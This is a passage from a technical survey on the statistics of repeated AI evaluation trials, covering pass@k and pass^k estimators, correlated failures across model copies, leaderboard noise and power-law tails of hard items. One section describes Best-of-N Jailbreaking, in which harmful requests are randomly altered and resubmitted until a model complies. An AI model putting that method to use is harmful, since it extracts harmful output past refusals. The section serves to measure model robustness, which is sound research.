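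Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independently developed programs generally would not fail independently. They defined the intensity of an input as the proportion of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. An input corresponds to an item, a program to a trial, and the intensity to 1 − p. They assumed that versions fail independently on any given input, and proved that failures are independent overall only if the intensity is the same on practically every input. Otherwise, the variance of the intensity adds to the chance that two versions fail together, just as Var(p) does for two copies of a model. They also doubted that "a single scalar correlation coefficient" could capture the problem, and used the whole distribution of intensities instead.

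Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real intensities, so they assumed some. In one example, 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. A single version therefore fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the assumed intensities, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. Adding versions can also make a system less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input where more than half of all versions fail.

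In this model all the versions come from one population of programmers, much as copies come from one AI model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed them to come from different development methods, each with its own difficult inputs. For two AI models X and Y on a shared random item, their result becomes

P(both fail) = (1 − m_X)(1 − m_Y) + Cov(p_X, p_Y).

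For two different models, the covariance between their success probabilities replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose X has p = 0.9 on half of the items and 0.5 on the other half, while Y has the reverse. Both average 0.7, so independent failures would coincide 9% of the time. Two copies of X both fail 13% of the time, while one copy of X and one of Y both fail only 5% of the time.

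There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one programming experiment and a negative one in another, where the researchers had planted errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), who report these results in *Modelling software design diversity*, call the second case rather contrived. They also point out that a second method with very different weaknesses can still be a bad choice if its programs are much less reliable on average.

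The first of those experiments, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, had 27 students each write a missile-launch decision program and ran the programs on a million test inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial screening. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

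Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from a single bad program, which any two better programs could outvote. Voting did not eliminate the shared mistake, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

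Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs from 12 models for 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes among three or five programs. Mixing models made joint failure less common, but the programs still failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict. Votes that mixed models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for votes among programs from one model. The calculation for independent failures treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

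## Estimating the rates from a limited number of trials

An evaluator who has run n trials on an item doesn't know p, only the number of successes, c. The simplest way to estimate pass@k or pass^k is to run k trials per item and take the fraction of items with at least one success for pass@k, or with k successes for pass^k. This gives the right answer on average but is noisy, because each item contributes a single yes or no.

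### Averaging over subsets of the trials

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, ran 200 trials per item for values of k up to 100 and used all of them. Their estimate of pass@k for one item is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Yao and colleagues gave the counterpart for pass^k:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The benchmark's estimate is the average of these values over its items.

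Both formulas average over every subset of k trials. Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 trials and k is 3. The ten trials have 120 subsets of three. All three trials are successes in 35 of these subsets, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. One subset consists of three failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992.

Any three different trials, picked without looking at the results, are independent attempts, so all three succeed with probability p³. The fraction of the 120 possible choices in which all three succeed therefore has expected value p³, which makes it an *unbiased* estimator of p³. Overlap between the choices affects its variance but not its expected value.

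Milletarì and Kundu derive that variance by counting the overlaps. If two subsets of size k share r trials, all the trials in both succeed with probability p^(2k−r). For the pass^k estimate this gives

variance = Σ w_r (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k,

where w_r is the chance that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r trials. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. If p is 0.7, the estimate of pass^3 has a standard error of 0.22 with ten trials, compared with 0.47 for a single batch of three. Milletarì and Kundu also cite two anonymous manuscripts submitted to the ICLR 2027 conference, *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts* and *Are agent reliability rankings real?*. Both analyse the same finite-sample uncertainty, but neither carries it up from single items to groups of items.

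Both estimators require k ≤ n because they use subsets of k trials. For k > n, no unbiased estimate exists without assumptions about F, because the expected value of anything computed from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while p^k has degree k. When k = n, the only subset is the full set of trials. *BC-Bench* (2026), a set of programming tasks for business software, has five trials per task and reports pass^5, which is therefore the share of tasks with five successes.

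The trials must also come from one pipeline. Chen and colleagues found that a mid-sized version of Codex did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, and they compared models of different sizes using each rate at its best temperature. Two rates published this way come from different distributions F, so the conversion formulas given earlier do not apply to them.

### The bias from plugging in the observed rate

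Using the observed rate c/n in place of p overestimates pass^3 and underestimates pass@3 on average. With 7 successes in 10 trials, it gives 0.343 for pass^3 and 0.973 for pass@3, while the unbiased estimates are 0.292 and 0.992. If p is 0.7, the true pass^3 is 0.343, but the estimate from c/n averages 0.386 over many repetitions of the ten trials. The true pass@3 is 0.973, and the estimate averages 0.953.

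The estimate (c/n)^k is biased because it is the chance of drawing k successes when the same trial can be drawn more than once. Of the 1,000 ordered ways to draw three times from ten trials with replacement, 280 use some trial at least twice. A repeated trial has the same outcome each time, so the draws are all successes too often, which inflates the estimate of pass^k, and all failures too often, which lowers the estimate of pass@k. For k = 2, the bias has magnitude p(1 − p)/n in both cases.

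With one trial per item, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, and the shortcut gives the average success rate for both pass@k and pass^k at every k. Any model's results then look like those on benchmark B, where retries never help. Adding items doesn't fix this, because the error has the same sign on every item. On a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, Tironi and colleagues found that the shortcut missed pass^k by an average of 1.2 percentage points even when k was no larger than n. They recommend the unbiased estimators whenever there are enough trials.

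The bias also depends on n, so comparisons between models with different numbers of trials are unfair. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates pass@k when n is more than five times k, so a model can seem to improve just because it had more trials. With pass^k, the model with fewer trials has the advantage.

### Items with no successes

When c is 0, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to n, but p may still be above 0, as the first section explained. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the usual 95% upper limit on p is roughly 0.14. If p is at that limit, 20 fresh copies would all fail on the item about 5% of the time, compared with every time if p is 0.

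The usual standard error does not show this at all. For an observed success rate c/n, it is the square root of (c/n)(1 − c/n)/n, which is zero when c is 0. Milletarì and Kundu point out that their exact variances have the same weakness in practice. The formulas are correct at the true p, but the evaluator has to insert an estimate, and an estimate of 0 or 1 gives a standard error of zero. For Claude Opus 5, the calculation would treat p as exactly known on the 347 business tasks that the model always passed or always failed, including all the tasks that matter most for joint failure.

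These false zeros have little effect on the estimated error of average success once many items are combined. Dividing (c/n)(1 − c/n) by n − 1 instead of n gives an unbiased estimate of each item's trial variance, so overestimates on some items offset the false zeros on others. No such correction exists for pass^k or pass@k when k is more than half of n, because the variance then involves a power of p higher than n trials can estimate without bias.

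### More items or more trials

Suppose the M items in a benchmark are independent draws from a wider population, and each gets n trials. The variance of the measured average success is

Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(M·n).

The first term comes from the choice of items and the second from randomness between trials. More trials reduce only the second. In the two-task example from the first section, Var(p) was 0.0675 and E[p(1 − p)] was 0.16. Benchmarks drawn from a population with that spread would have these standard errors:

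| Items | Trials per item | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

The best way to estimate average success from a fixed number of trials is to test as many items as possible, with one trial each. This is a bad design for estimating joint failure, because one trial per item gives no information about how p varies across items. Estimating R(20) without assumptions about the distribution of p requires at least 20 trials on each item.

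Evaluators sometimes treat all M·n results as independent, ignoring which item each came from. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the consequences with 20 tasks, drawing each p uniformly between 0 and 1 and running 20 trials per task. The average was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping of trials by task. Pooling the 400 trials gave a standard error of 0.025, just over a third of that. The pooled standard error kept shrinking as they added trials, even though the number of tasks stayed at 20.

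The cause is the same correlation that makes copies fail together. With p evenly spread and 20 trials on each of 20 items, the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ from the previous section is 7.3, so the 400 trials give about as much information as 55 single trials on separate items. Even unlimited trials on those 20 items would give only as much as 60.

The two terms also apply to pass@k and pass^k, with (1 − p)^k or p^k, respectively, in place of p and the variance from the subset calculation in the second term. It is easier in practice to compute the estimate for each item, take the standard deviation of these M values and divide by √M. If the items are independent draws, the resulting standard error includes both sources of error, and this method works even when k = n.

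If the evaluator cares only about the benchmark's own items, the first term drops out and more trials can make the error as small as desired. *BC-Bench* computes its interval for the average by resampling the success rates of its five runs, so the interval covers variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. The remaining error can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that average success in a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Researchers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from one run per item, and some of these may be noise.

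Independence between items is also an assumption. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that tasks within one computer application share menus and navigation, so an agent that fails one is likely to fail others. Treating these tasks as independent can make intervals too narrow or too wide. When items are grouped this way, the number of groups may limit precision more than the number of items does.

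### Comparing models

The gaps between adjacent scores on a leaderboard are often smaller than these errors. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and requires at least five trials on each. An analysis posted on LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, treats the tasks as a sample and finds that 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent agents on the leaderboard differ by no more than noise. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

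Two models are usually tested on the same items, so the uncertainty in the difference between their average success rates depends on how much p_X − p_Y varies from item to item. This can be much less than the variation in p itself. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of Qwen3.8-27B before and after training, average success on 98 retail tasks rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, but Milletarì and Kundu give a standard error of only 0.8 points for the 3.9-point difference.

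The standard error of 0.8 is about what randomness between trials alone would produce, judging by the other reported figures. The gap is therefore good evidence that the trained model does better on these 98 tasks. A claim about retail tasks in general would need a larger standard error, because the gap can also vary from task to task.

More data of the wrong kind may not settle a ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pools evidence from several agent benchmarks and still finds wide ranges of possible ranks, with many neighbouring models almost equally likely to fall in either order. It recommends first deciding what the ranking should identify, such as the best model or the best combination of model and scaffold, and then collecting the data that would reduce uncertainty about that ranking.

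### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of average success. The method initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each item, so the estimate of p after c successes in n trials is (c + 1)/(n + 2). An item with no successes in 20 trials gets an estimate of 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.043, whereas the usual standard error would be zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The method also handles partial credit.

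Hariri and colleagues prove that this estimate, averaged over the items, always ranks models in the same order as plain average success. Its advantage is that it comes with a measure of uncertainty, which they use to let neighbouring models share a rank unless the evidence for their order reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 20 models with 80 trials per question fell into only 11 ranks.

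A simulation with 30 questions used two artificial models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per question, the better model scored higher 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 trials per question. These figures assume that the evaluator cares only about those 30 questions. If the models' values of p typically differed by around 20 points on a question, in either direction, the choice of questions alone would add a standard error of 3.7 points to the estimate of the 1.3-point gap, however many trials the evaluator ran.

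Hariri and colleagues argue against pass@k mostly because its rankings settle slowly. With 11 models on another competition, HMMT 2025, the Bayesian ranking matched the final one after about 44 trials on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. But the final ranking was based on average success over all 80 trials. Pass@k measures something else and can rank models differently even with perfect data, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, so part of its slow convergence may reflect that difference rather than noise. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no closed formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu answer this with their derivation.

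Their software package, scorio, also offers Bayesian intervals for pass@k and pass^k. The choice of prior matters more for these intervals than for the average. Under a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, each count from 0 to 20 successes would occur on about 24 of the 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 had no successes on 106 tasks. For each of those, the uniform prior implies a 49% chance of at least one success in another 20 attempts. That is probably too optimistic, because the model failed every attempt on more than four times as many tasks as the prior predicts.

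## Power-law pass@k and the share of very hard items

On an item with p = 0.01, all k trials fail with probability 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 trials, 0.004% for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. For any item with p above 0, this probability falls exponentially with k. The average over a whole benchmark falls much more slowly, because some items have a p very close to zero.

### The measured curves

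Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran language models 10,000 times per item on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 250 times per item on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Pass@k kept rising as k grew in almost every case. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

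Most of these curves were close to a simple formula. In the form that later papers use, it is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive constants, fitted separately for each model and benchmark. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula is a straight line with slope −b. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the joint failure rate R(k), so R(k) also falls as k^(−b).

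Some results did not follow the power law. Llama-3-8B-Instruct deviated visibly from it on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs. All eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem in all 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the formula is surprising because, for one item and large k, −log(pass@k) is approximately (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k. They plotted the MATH items individually for the Pythia models, and each curve fell exponentially, although the average over items followed a power law.

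### How exponentials add up to a power law

Suppose a benchmark has some items with p around 0.1, some around 0.01, some around 0.001 and so on. After 100 trials, the model has almost certainly solved the first group and about two-thirds of the second, but few of the rest. After 1,000 trials, it has almost certainly solved the second group too. The failures that remain after k trials come mostly from items with p below about 1/k, so how fast R(k) falls depends on how quickly the share of such items shrinks as k grows.

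To make this exact, let f be the density of F, meaning the share of items per unit of p, and suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is small. The joint failure rate is

R(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, only values of p up to a few times 1/k contribute much, and there (1 − p)^k is nearly e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

R(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

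The last integral is the definition of the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to fractions. Γ(1) is 1 and Γ(0.3) is about 2.99.

This is the first of two theorems in the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same formula with the same substitution. The proof by Schaeffer and colleagues has a small gap because it cuts the integral at p = c/k for a constant c and bounds the discarded part by e^(−c), which does not shrink as k grows. Cutting at a fixed small δ closes the gap, because the discarded part is then at most (1 − δ)^k.

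The constant is different if C describes the share of items instead of the density. If F(x) ≈ C·x^b, the density is b·C·x^(b−1), and since b·Γ(b) = Γ(1 + b), the formula becomes

R(k) ≈ C·Γ(1 + b)·k^(−b).

Both versions have the same exponent, but confusing their constants gives an error of more than a factor of three when b = 0.3. In the second version, C·k^(−b) is F(1/k). Since Γ(1 + b) lies between 0.88 and 1 for any b between 0 and 1, R(k) is roughly the share of items with p below 1/k.

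### Uniform and Beta distributions

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral gives the exact formula used earlier:

R(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

If per-item success probabilities are uniform on [0, 1], their density is 1 everywhere, so C and b are both 1 and the theorem approximates 1 − pass@k as 1/k. The exact value is 1/(k + 1), so the approximation is 1% too high at k = 100.

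The Beta distribution is a more flexible family, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α sets its shape near p = 0, and β sets its shape near p = 1. Integrating gives

R(k) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k)) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α).

The tail exponent is therefore α. Exchanging successes and failures replaces p with 1 − p and swaps α with β, so

pass^k ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(α)]·k^(−β).

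The slope of the pass^k curve at large k thus depends on the items near p = 1, which the model almost always solves. Two populations can share that slope and have very different numbers of hard items. For example, under both Beta(0.3, 1) and Beta(0.6, 1), pass^k equals α/(α + k), which falls as 1/k at large k. Pass^100 is 0.3% for the first and 0.6% for the second, but R(10,000) is 5.7% for the first and 0.36% for the second, a sixteenfold difference. The slope alone does not determine this difference, but the exact pass^k curve does, because it determines F by Hausdorff's theorem.

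### From the curve back to the items

The second theorem states the converse, that if −log(pass@k) approaches A·k^(−b) as k goes to infinity, then the density near zero approaches (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1). This result would let a reader infer the number of very hard items from a published curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the result under what they call mild regularity assumptions. F must have no atom at 0, and its density must be continuous, without pathological oscillations, on an interval starting at and including 0. Taken literally, the continuity condition rules out the cases of interest. Every exponent b that they fitted to real data is below 0.5, and when b is below 1, p^(b−1) grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the density cannot be continuous there. Requiring continuity only for p above 0 removes the contradiction.

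The central step of the proof also has a difficulty. It shows that an *average* of the density over small p has the right size, then concludes that the density itself must follow p^(b−1). An average can follow a power law while the density oscillates around it. For example, the density C·p^(b−1)·(1 + ½ sin(1/p)) oscillates ever faster as p approaches 0 but still leads to C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). Assuming that the density is monotonic near zero would exclude such cases, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention this assumption in a remark after the proof.

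Working with shares of items avoids the problem. In 1914, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved a theorem that relates the behaviour of a distribution near zero to its Laplace transform, an average of decaying exponentials. Jovan Karamata found a much simpler proof in 1930. R(k) is such an average, because (1 − p)^k equals e^(−kσ) with σ = −log(1 − p). The theorem implies that R(k) approaches A·k^(−b) as k goes to infinity exactly when F(x) approaches A·x^b/Γ(1 + b) as x goes to 0. The theorem needs no assumption about the density, since F can only rise as x grows. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, made the same connection and suggested inverting the transform of a measured pass@k curve to recover how difficulty is distributed.

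All these results concern the limit of infinite k. Items with p far below 1/k almost always fail all k trials, so how p varies among them barely affects a curve that stops at k.

### Power-law tail, zero atom or smallest positive p

Besides a power law, F can have two other simple shapes at its lower end. One is an atom at zero, where some items are impossible and R(k) levels off at their share. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at exactly one of 128 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong. R(k) on that set cannot fall below 1/128, or 0.8%, for any k.

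If instead every item has p of at least some positive minimum, R(k) is at most (1 − minimum)^k and eventually falls exponentially. Every finite benchmark without impossible items has such a minimum, which is the p of its hardest item. A power law can therefore only approximate R(k) on such a benchmark over a limited range of k, or describe a wider population of items.

To compare the three shapes, take a population in which F(x) = x^0.3. About 1.6% of its items have p below one in a million. Now change only those items, either by making them impossible or by setting p to exactly one in a million on each:

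| Trials on one item | R(k), power law throughout | R(k), hardest items at p = 0 | R(k), hardest items at p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.66% | 5.67% | 5.65% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.42% | 1.70% | 0.70% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.71% | 1.58% | 0.00007% |

The three curves differ by at most about 0.02 percentage points up to 10,000 trials. In a benchmark of 128 items, the altered 1.6% would be two items, and each would probably fail all 10,000 trials in all three cases. But if ten million copies attempt the same item, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 63 in one case and less than one in a million in another.

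A fairly straight line up to k = 10,000 need not come from a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues analyse the reciprocal distribution, in which p is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between its smallest and largest values. They show that, under this distribution, the probability that all k trials fail eventually falls exponentially with k. Suppose p ranges from one in a million to 1. Pass@k is then 7%, 21%, 38%, 54% and 71% for k = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The power law −log(pass@k) = 2.62·k^(−0.216) matches all five values to within 1.5 percentage points. Extended to ten million trials, it predicts that all of them fail on 7.7% of items, but the true figure is about 3 in 10 million.

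### Pythia on mathematics problems

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula to seven Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. The last column of this table follows from their fitted values of a and b:

| Model size (parameters) | Fitted exponent b | R(10,000) according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 74% |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 39% |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 33% |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 26% |
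| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 17% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 16% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 13% |

The exponent rises with size. For the smallest model, halving −log(pass@k) takes 36 times as many trials, compared with 6.5 times for the largest.

The theorems apply when pass@k is close to 1, but the smaller models are still far below 1 at 10,000 trials. On the fitted curve of the 70-million-parameter model, −log(pass@k) is 1.34 at 10,000 trials and R(k) is 0.74, so the two are not interchangeable. R(k) is falling there only as k^(−0.09), with an exponent less than half the fitted one. For the largest model the exponents are close, 0.35 for R(k) and 0.37 for the fit. The fitted b is therefore a poor guide to the tail exponent of a weak model, even leaving aside what happens beyond 10,000 trials.

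Brown and colleagues had noticed a different pattern, that the pass@k curves of models from one family look like copies of the same S-shaped curve shifted sideways. If a larger model needed a fixed fraction of the trials that a smaller one needs, a would change but b would not. Since b rises, the curves cannot be both exact shifted copies and power laws. Either their shapes differ, or they are not quite power laws and the weaker models are still on an earlier, flatter part of the curve.

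Schaeffer and colleagues also directly examined the distribution of observed success rates. Most rates were very low, with maximum values often around 0.01 or 0.1, and a fitted distribution with a power-law tail matched them well. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the observed rates and the pass@k curve come from the same success counts. The two would agree up to 10,000 trials regardless of what the items with much smaller p were like.

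### A model without the tail

The second dataset came from the Best-of-N Jailbreaking attack. Attackers submitted randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests until the model complied or they had made 10,000 attempts. Here a trial succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer, so the "hard" items are the requests it almost always refuses. The fitted exponents for text attacks ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini.

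Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception. Its −log(pass@k) fell faster than any power law, and the attack eventually succeeded on all 159 requests. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that it lacked a heavy tail of highly resistant requests. This pattern is expected when the smallest positive p is large enough for its effect to show within 10,000 attempts.

The result supports the theory, but it comes from one model and a small sample. If 1.9% of similar requests were practically impossible to jailbreak, a random set of 159 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A wider population could therefore have a small atom at zero that does not appear in this dataset.

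### Where the tail might come from

The theorems explain how a power-law tail produces a power-law curve, but not why F should have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, avoiding those that are too easy or too hard. The other is that researchers may be more likely to study and publish a striking straight line than an irregular curve. Neither conjecture has been tested yet. A deliberate spread of difficulty would explain why some items are hard, but it gives no particular reason for their number to follow a power of p.

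*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write modular code, gives a more specific interpretation. It treats an item as solved after about 1/p trials and measures its difficulty as h = log(1/p). The fitted formula then implies that the share of items with difficulty at most h is exp(−a·e^(−bh)), a Gumbel distribution, which arises as the largest of several independent, exponentially distributed quantities. Each item might therefore have several hidden kinds of difficulty, with the largest determining its overall difficulty.

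This would explain why the formula fits even where pass@k is far below 1, which the theorems do not explain. But an exponential distribution of difficulty, log(1/p), is already a power law in p, because if the share of items with difficulty above h is e^(−bh), the share with p below x is x^b. This leaves unexplained why each separate difficulty should be exponentially distributed.

Levi's 2024 model assumes a system has memorised every correct answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Each item has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. Because Levi's α and β describe the failure probability, β is the tail exponent. Fits to the curves of Brown and colleagues gave a β of about 0.35 and an α between 2 and 20, which implies average success rates between roughly 2% and 15% before the model multiplies pass@k by a ceiling factor. If the ceiling is 0.9, R(k) levels off at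 0.1, as it would with a zero atom of 10%. The model assumes the Beta distribution as one way to represent a mixture of easy and hard items, so it describes the tail without explaining it.

Levi found that a different model fits the same curves at large k. Every item has the same failure probability q, but the trials are correlated, so the i-th counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent trial. When κ is 1, k trials are equivalent to about log k independent trials, and the probability that all of them fail is about q^(log k), which equals k^(−log(1/q)). With q = 0.7, this is a power law with exponent 0.36, even though all items are equally difficult. Brown and colleagues sampled their attempts independently, so a heavy tail of very hard items is the better explanation for their data. When agents share a server or a memory, their trials may be correlated, and the shape of the curve alone could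 not distinguish between the two explanations.

### How training changes the exponent

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) proposes a solvable model in which the exponent depends on training. The task is to predict a number from an input when the correct answer is noisy, more so for some inputs than others. After training, the system makes one fixed prediction per input. Each trial draws a fresh noisy answer and succeeds if that answer is within a set tolerance of the prediction. With language models, the output varies and the correct answer is fixed, but Levi argues that this reversal changes only the constants.

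Suppose first that the system has learned the average answer perfectly. On a very noisy input, the possible answers are so spread out that few land within the tolerance. Let τ be the precision of the answer (the inverse of its variance, up to a constant). For small τ, p is proportional to √τ. Levi assumes that the share of inputs with precision below t is proportional to t^(β/2) for small t. The share with p below x is then proportional to x^β, so R(k) falls as k^(−β).

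An undertrained system also has inputs on which its prediction is far from the average answer. These are hard for it even when the noise is moderate, and they add a second term to the joint failure rate:

R(k) ≈ P·k^(−β) + Q·k^(−γ).

The exponent γ grows as the prediction error shrinks. At large k, the term that falls more slowly dominates, so the effective exponent is the smaller of β and γ. More training data therefore steepens the curve until γ reaches β. The exponent then stays at β, though more training can still lower the constant.

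Levi observed this rise and plateau in simulations and in two experiments. One used image classification, with disagreement between human labellers as the noise. The other trained a small language model on a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 grade-school mathematics problems.

The Pythia exponents also rise, but with model size instead of training data, and they show no clear plateau. Levi warns that a more capable model may effectively simplify the task, so the plateau could differ between models. The analysis of training error assumes that β is above 2, to keep the average noise finite, while the exponents fitted to language models are below 0.5. Levi expects the results for pass@k to hold at smaller β, but for language models the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

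The effect may also depend on the kind of training. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. In the version studied there, each update weights a problem in proportion to p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. A problem with p = 0.001 gets about 1/250 of the peak weight. Such training could therefore leave much of the hard-item tail in place, which would fit the earlier result for Qwen3.8-27B.

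## How much of the distribution can be recovered without assuming its shape

The theorems that link a power-law pass@k curve to the hard-item tail apply in the limit of infinitely many trials, but real evaluations often run only 5 to 20 trials per item. Singh and Singh worked out what an analyst can learn from such an evaluation without assuming a shape for F. Testing more items helps less than one might expect.

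### What n trials per item determine

Suppose an evaluator draws items independently from F, runs n trials on each, and records the share of items with 0 successes, 1 success, and so on up to n. As the number of items grows, these shares approach fixed values, which together form the *count law*. Singh and Singh assume conditional independence and the same n for every item, and they use only the shares, not the counts for individual items.

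An item with success probability p has exactly c successes in n attempts with probability C(n,c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). This is a polynomial in p of degree n, so its average over the items depends only on the first n moments of F. Conversely, averaging the subset formula C(c,k)/C(n,k) over the count law gives pass^k, the k-th moment of F, for every k from 1 to n. The count law and the first n moments therefore contain the same information.

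The count law determines R(k) for every k up to n. For larger k, R(k) also depends on moments that the count law generally does not determine. Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n there are two distributions with the same count law but different values of R(k).

With n = 2 trials per item, benchmarks C and D from an earlier section both have no successes on 5% of items, one success on 10% and two on 85%. However many items an evaluator tests twice each, the results can't show whether all the failures come from items with a success probability of one half, as on C, or many come from impossible items, as on D. A third trial per item would distinguish the two benchmarks, because their values of R(3) differ.

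Adding items makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating higher moments requires more trials per item. When k is above n, the *identified set* for R(k), meaning all the values compatible with the count law, is usually an interval, and adding items cannot shrink it.

### Same counts, different tails

The count law can leave even the general shape of the joint failure curve open. Take three trials per item and let p be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each count from 0 to 3 then occurs on a quarter of the items. The same happens if half the items have p = 0.211 and the other half have p = 0.789 (more exactly, ½ ± 1/√12). The two distributions share their first three moments and then part:

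| Trials on one item | R(k), p evenly spread | R(k), two values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.99% | about 1 in 40 billion |

R(k) falls as 1/k when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the tail exponent is 1. If p takes only two values, R(k) falls exponentially and has no power-law tail.

The two values come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points. Singh and Singh use it to match the uniform distribution for 64 trials, for which 33 points are enough. The smallest point is near p = 0.0013. No evaluation with 64 trials per item could distinguish the two distributions, yet at 10,000 trials R(k) is about 1 in 10,000 for the uniform distribution and about 8 in a billion for the 33 points.

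Knowing the tail exponent would not be enough either, because the constant in front can still vary. Singh and Singh add to the uniform density 0.8 times a Legendre polynomial of degree 65, which integrates to zero against every polynomial of lower degree. This leaves the distribution of success counts in 64 trials unchanged but lowers the density at p = 0 from 1 to 0.2. The tail exponent is 1 in both cases, but as k grows, R(k) approaches one fifth of its value under the uniform density.

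A similar wave can also change the tail exponent. The density 2p has a tail exponent of 2, and adding a suitable wave of height 1/4,290 lowers it to 1 without changing the 64-trial count law. At k = 1,000,000, this raises R(k) from about 2 in a trillion to about 2 in 10 billion.

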